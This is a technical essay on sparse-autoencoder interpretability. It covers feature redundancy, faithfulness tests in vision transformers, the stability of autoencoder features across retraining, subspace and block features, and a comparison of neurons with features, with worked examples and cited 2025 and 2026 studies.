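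Suppose three features fire on the same patch: one for wheels, one for wheels with a strut and one for wheels on tarmac. Their directions overlap, and each adds 1 to a "wheel" signal. A later layer turns the total signal s into a contribution to the logit for the Boeing 737:

$$L(s) = \frac{10\,s}{s + 0.5}$$

This curve rises steeply at first and then levels off.

| Features suppressed | Signal left | Contribution to the logit | Drop |
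|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8.57 | – |
| Any one | 2 | 8.00 | 0.57 |
| Any two | 1 | 6.67 | 1.90 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 8.57 |

The three single effects add up to 1.71, a fifth of the group's effect. When only one feature is suppressed, the other two keep the signal on the flat part of the curve, so the sum leaves out the steep part, where most of the loss occurs. The sum can also be too large. If the later layer responded only when all three features were active, suppressing any one would cause the full loss of 8.57, and the sum would be three times the group's effect.

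Sharma's classifier has almost no curve of this kind after the autoencoder, so the logit drops from suppressing features separately should nearly sum to the drop from suppressing them together. Its predictions can still change abruptly. If the true family leads by 0.3 and each of three features adds 0.113 to that lead, suppressing all three reverses the prediction even though suppressing any one does not.

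### Keeping and removing groups in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested groups of features in DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. It trained autoencoders on every layer. For each image, it started at the last layer, used gradients to estimate how much each feature adds to the class logit, and kept the k features with the largest estimates. It then moved back one layer at a time, keeping the k features with the most influence on those already chosen.

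The first test keeps only the chosen group. If m is the class logit minus the average logit, the share of the model's behaviour that the group reproduces is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{group}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

If m is 12 for the full model, 2 with nothing kept and 9 with only the group kept, faithfulness is 70 percent. The second test sets the group's features to their median activations, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much is lost. The table gives averages over a range of group sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

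| Group | Kept alone: transformer | Kept alone: DINOv2 | Kept alone: CLIP | Lost on removal: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 99.6% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 78.1% |
| Chosen neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% | 94.2% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% | 81.0% |

Removing a group of features is a poor test of whether the group is well chosen, because removing random features already destroys most of the prediction. Rebuilding the prediction from a group is a better test because it is much less likely to succeed by chance. The chosen features rebuild the prediction far better than random features or the same number of neurons.

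The percentages for these groups need qualifying because a group may include a layer's reconstruction error as well as features. The method chooses a new group for each image, and the group's members need not share a meaning. For an image of a Granny Smith apple, the group has features for green things, round things and, from layer 9, Granny Smiths. The study averages each feature's activation over all patches, so its results show that features can be useful together, but not that any of them isolates an object.

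The same study shows that a single feature can matter. The transformer had learned to associate freight cars with graffiti, a misleading cue. For seven classes with such cues, the study suppressed one feature per class and tested how well the model separated photographs of the cue alone from photographs of the real object. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 85 percent. A method that analyses the whole training set for each class reached 0.917.

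Redundancy may hide a feature's effect, which would explain the difference from the aircraft features. A photograph of graffiti without a freight car contains little other evidence for "freight car", so few other features can make up for the loss. An ordinary photograph of a 737 shows the nose, windows, wings and tail as well as the wheels, so other features may still support the prediction.

### Training the autoencoder again

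A researcher who wants to treat a feature as a part of the classifier should check that it doesn't depend on chance. The simplest check is to train the autoencoder again on the same activations, with a different random seed, and look for the feature in the new dictionary. Because the order of features is arbitrary, the comparison must first pair them up. For directions d_j in one run and d′_j in the other, a common score is

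$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_j,\ d'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

where π gives each feature a different partner. Identical dictionaries score 1.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran this test on vision models in *Archetypal SAE*, with four runs for each setting. On DINOv2, TopK autoencoders with 2,000 features scored 0.54, and the plain ReLU design with a sparsity penalty scored 0.71. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean that half of the features return and half are new. But it could also mean that every feature has a partner about 57 degrees away. The distribution of the individual cosines would distinguish these cases.

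Their remedy is to build each feature's direction as a weighted average of real activation vectors, with a small allowance for deviation. Stability on DINOv2 rose to 0.93, and the share of variance kept hardly changed (89.3 percent, against 89.5 for TopK). The new directions are much more alike than TopK's, which makes it easier to find a close match between runs and may explain some of the gain. Initialization may also contribute. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at one of a fixed set of cluster centres, so two runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary.

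Another of their tests suggests that the gain is not just an artefact. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some feature detected each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 81 percent for TopK and 94 percent for the new design. Always answering "absent" would score 56 to 80 percent, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is rather weak.

The study also measured how closely features align with a classifier's weights for each class. On a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, the best-aligned TopK feature for a class had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 with that class's weights, and this hardly changed between dictionaries of 512 and 32,000 features. A single feature this weakly aligned can affect the class score only weakly relative to its size, like the aircraft features. The loosest version of the new design reached 0.43 with about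 8,000 features, so the weak alignment comes partly from how the autoencoder was trained.

### Reproducibility in language models

Language-model researchers have run larger versions of the retraining test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of features returned in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent returned in at most 5 percent of them. Suppressing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than suppressing a quarter as many stable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often.

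Stable features mostly disappeared in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written labels could still score well, so a convincing label doesn't show that a feature will reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

The plain ReLU design that Sharma used was more stable than TopK both here and on DINOv2. In GPT-2, 81 percent of the ReLU autoencoder's features were stable when about 62 were active at a time, but only 76 percent were stable when 91 were active. The aircraft autoencoder may have hundreds of features active at a time, so its stability could be considerably lower.

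Good performance doesn't imply reproducible features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) with references trained on 500 million activation vectors. On Gemma, one autoencoder design trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But only 2 percent of features had a strict match, defined as cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. With 50 million vectors, 29 percent did.

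This experiment varies the amount of data, but the runs probably began with the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. Runs with different starting weights might share even fewer features. Their examples also show that moderately matched features can respond to different things. One pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, matches a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. The average for TopK on DINOv2 lies in that range.

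### The same space with different features

A retrained autoencoder may learn different features even when it has found the same structure. Suppose a model stores some information in a plane. One training run learns features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature from the other run is 0.5, so none would count as a match. Yet either set can reconstruct any point in the plane. For a point at 0 degrees, the first run uses one feature at strength 1, and the second uses its features at 60 and 300 degrees, each at strength 1.

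Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which shared a plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same subspace, but its effective dimension was about 60 percent of that of the whole activation space. We might expect any direction to lie largely inside a subspace that large, so the overlap doesn't identify a small unit that someone could name.

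*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares the connections between features as well as their directions. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each feature in one layer would change each feature in the next. Li used TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than a graph of zeros.

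Matching features one to one gave a score of 0.22, while writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed gave 0.57. Some improvement was inevitable because combinations have more freedom, but they also beat random combinations of equal sparsity for every pair of runs. The scores are shares of the graph's squared size, so 0.57 doesn't mean 57 percent of the features agree. Only about 20 percent of feature directions could be fitted with a single counterpart.

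In a second comparison, much of the disagreement came from TopK's cutoff. For the features active in one seed, combinations scored 0.85 when they could include any feature from the other seed, but 0.47 when they could include only its active ones. Most of the drop came from excluding features that had just missed the cutoff. Sharma's ReLU autoencoder doesn't rank features against each other to decide which are active, so this source of disagreement should matter less there.

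Matching features by behaviour is a useful alternative to matching them by direction. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) compare features from separately trained autoencoders by how similarly they rank the same images in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. Sharma reports only one autoencoder, but someone could train ten on the same classifier and check whether each has a feature that ranks the test patches as feature 2545 does. If none does, but a few features together always predict feature 2545's activation, the group is the better unit.

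### Subspaces and curves

Some groups of features may represent parts of a single continuous quantity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that the language model Llama-3.1-8B arranges temperatures, colours and days of the week along curved sets of activation vectors. An autoencoder can represent such a curve with a few features that span all of it and fire together at every point, which is called capture, or with features that each cover one stretch, which is called tiling. In practice, the researchers mostly found a mixture of the two, called dilution, in which many redundant features vary in how selective they are.

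A vision model might arrange landing gear by viewing angle in the same way. Tiling would then give one feature for wheels seen from the side and another for wheels seen from the front. Each would have an oddly narrow label, and suppressing one would leave its neighbours active. These neighbours would be hard to find by looking for features that fire together, because features at opposite ends of a curve seldom do. Bhalla and colleagues therefore search for groups whose members fire together unusually often or rarely. On artificial data, this search recovered the original curves from an ordinary autoencoder.

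Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into training. Their autoencoder replaces each direction with a block of b directions, D_g, and each activation with a list of b numbers, z_g. The block contributes

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^{\top})(Q D_g)$$

for any rotation Q. The directions inside a block can thus rotate without changing the result, which makes the subspace the unit. The length of z_g shows how strongly the block is active, and its direction shows which version of the concept is present. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a block must switch on and off as a whole, since otherwise it breaks up into ordinary features.

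Some of the evidence for blocks comes from vision models. In DINOv3, concepts typically needed two to four dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder had one feature for a rabbit's face, while a block also placed the nose and the eyes in different parts of its subspace. In InceptionV1, several neurons that detect curves at different angles read from one continuous curve.

On artificial data, blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each concept, and single features recovered 53 percent. This comparison favours blocks by construction, because the artificial concepts included circles and spheres, and a single direction can capture at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle. The result shows that one feature isn't enough for such a concept, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen group of ordinary features would fail.

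The number of dimensions in a block also has to suit the concept. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) proposes blocks of different sizes. A block that is too large could represent wheels in one direction and boarding stairs in another, so it would still be polysemantic. Suppressing four dimensions tends to have a larger effect than suppressing one, so a fair control would be a random block of the same size and strength.

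### Keeping the feature and changing its description

A less drastic option is to give one feature several labels. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly sort neurons in language models into those with one mode, mostly one, or several. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

A feature or neuron may also need separate labels for what activates it and what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a language model neuron that is activated by two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and promotes the word "John" for both.

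Feature 2545 could be labeled "737 rear wheels" and "737 engine", each with its share of the total activation, which describes the evidence better than "landing gear" does. As with any longer label, the second entry should be kept only if it improves predictions on new patches. A researcher would also need to test each label's effect separately, because the classifier might use the feature when it responds to wheels but hardly at all when it responds to engines.

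An explanation can also include the feature's effective receptive field in each image, which would show that the feature fired on the engine because of the wheels. This solves the problem of displaced features, but the field differs from image to image, so it can't replace a general label. It also doesn't solve the other two problems, that suppressing the feature has little effect and that another training run may not find it.

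### The model's own neurons

Neurons can be studied without training an autoencoder, so they don't depend on its random seed, though retraining the vision model could still change them. The main evidence from vision is Cammarata's improved versions of InceptionV1, whose last layers are almost entirely interpretable. Cammarata presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis. The supporting studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap cover only language models.

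In the residual replacement results, groups of neurons reproduced predictions much less well than groups of features. This doesn't settle whether this view is wrong, because Tigges and colleagues probably use "neurons" for different units. They mean the hidden units inside each layer's feed-forward network. The residual replacement study worked on the vectors passed between layers, and its "neurons" appear to be the individual numbers in those vectors.

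The 768 numbers that Sharma's autoencoder rewrites are also a block's output. Someone should inspect the 3,072 hidden units in each ConvNeXt block of that stage to find out whether the classifier already separates wheels from engines.

Even clean neurons may not give short explanations. In language models, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models must keep for each word or word fragment to leave their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose about twentyfold. If vision models behave similarly, switching from features to neurons could make the individual parts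 easier to name without reducing the number a prediction needs.
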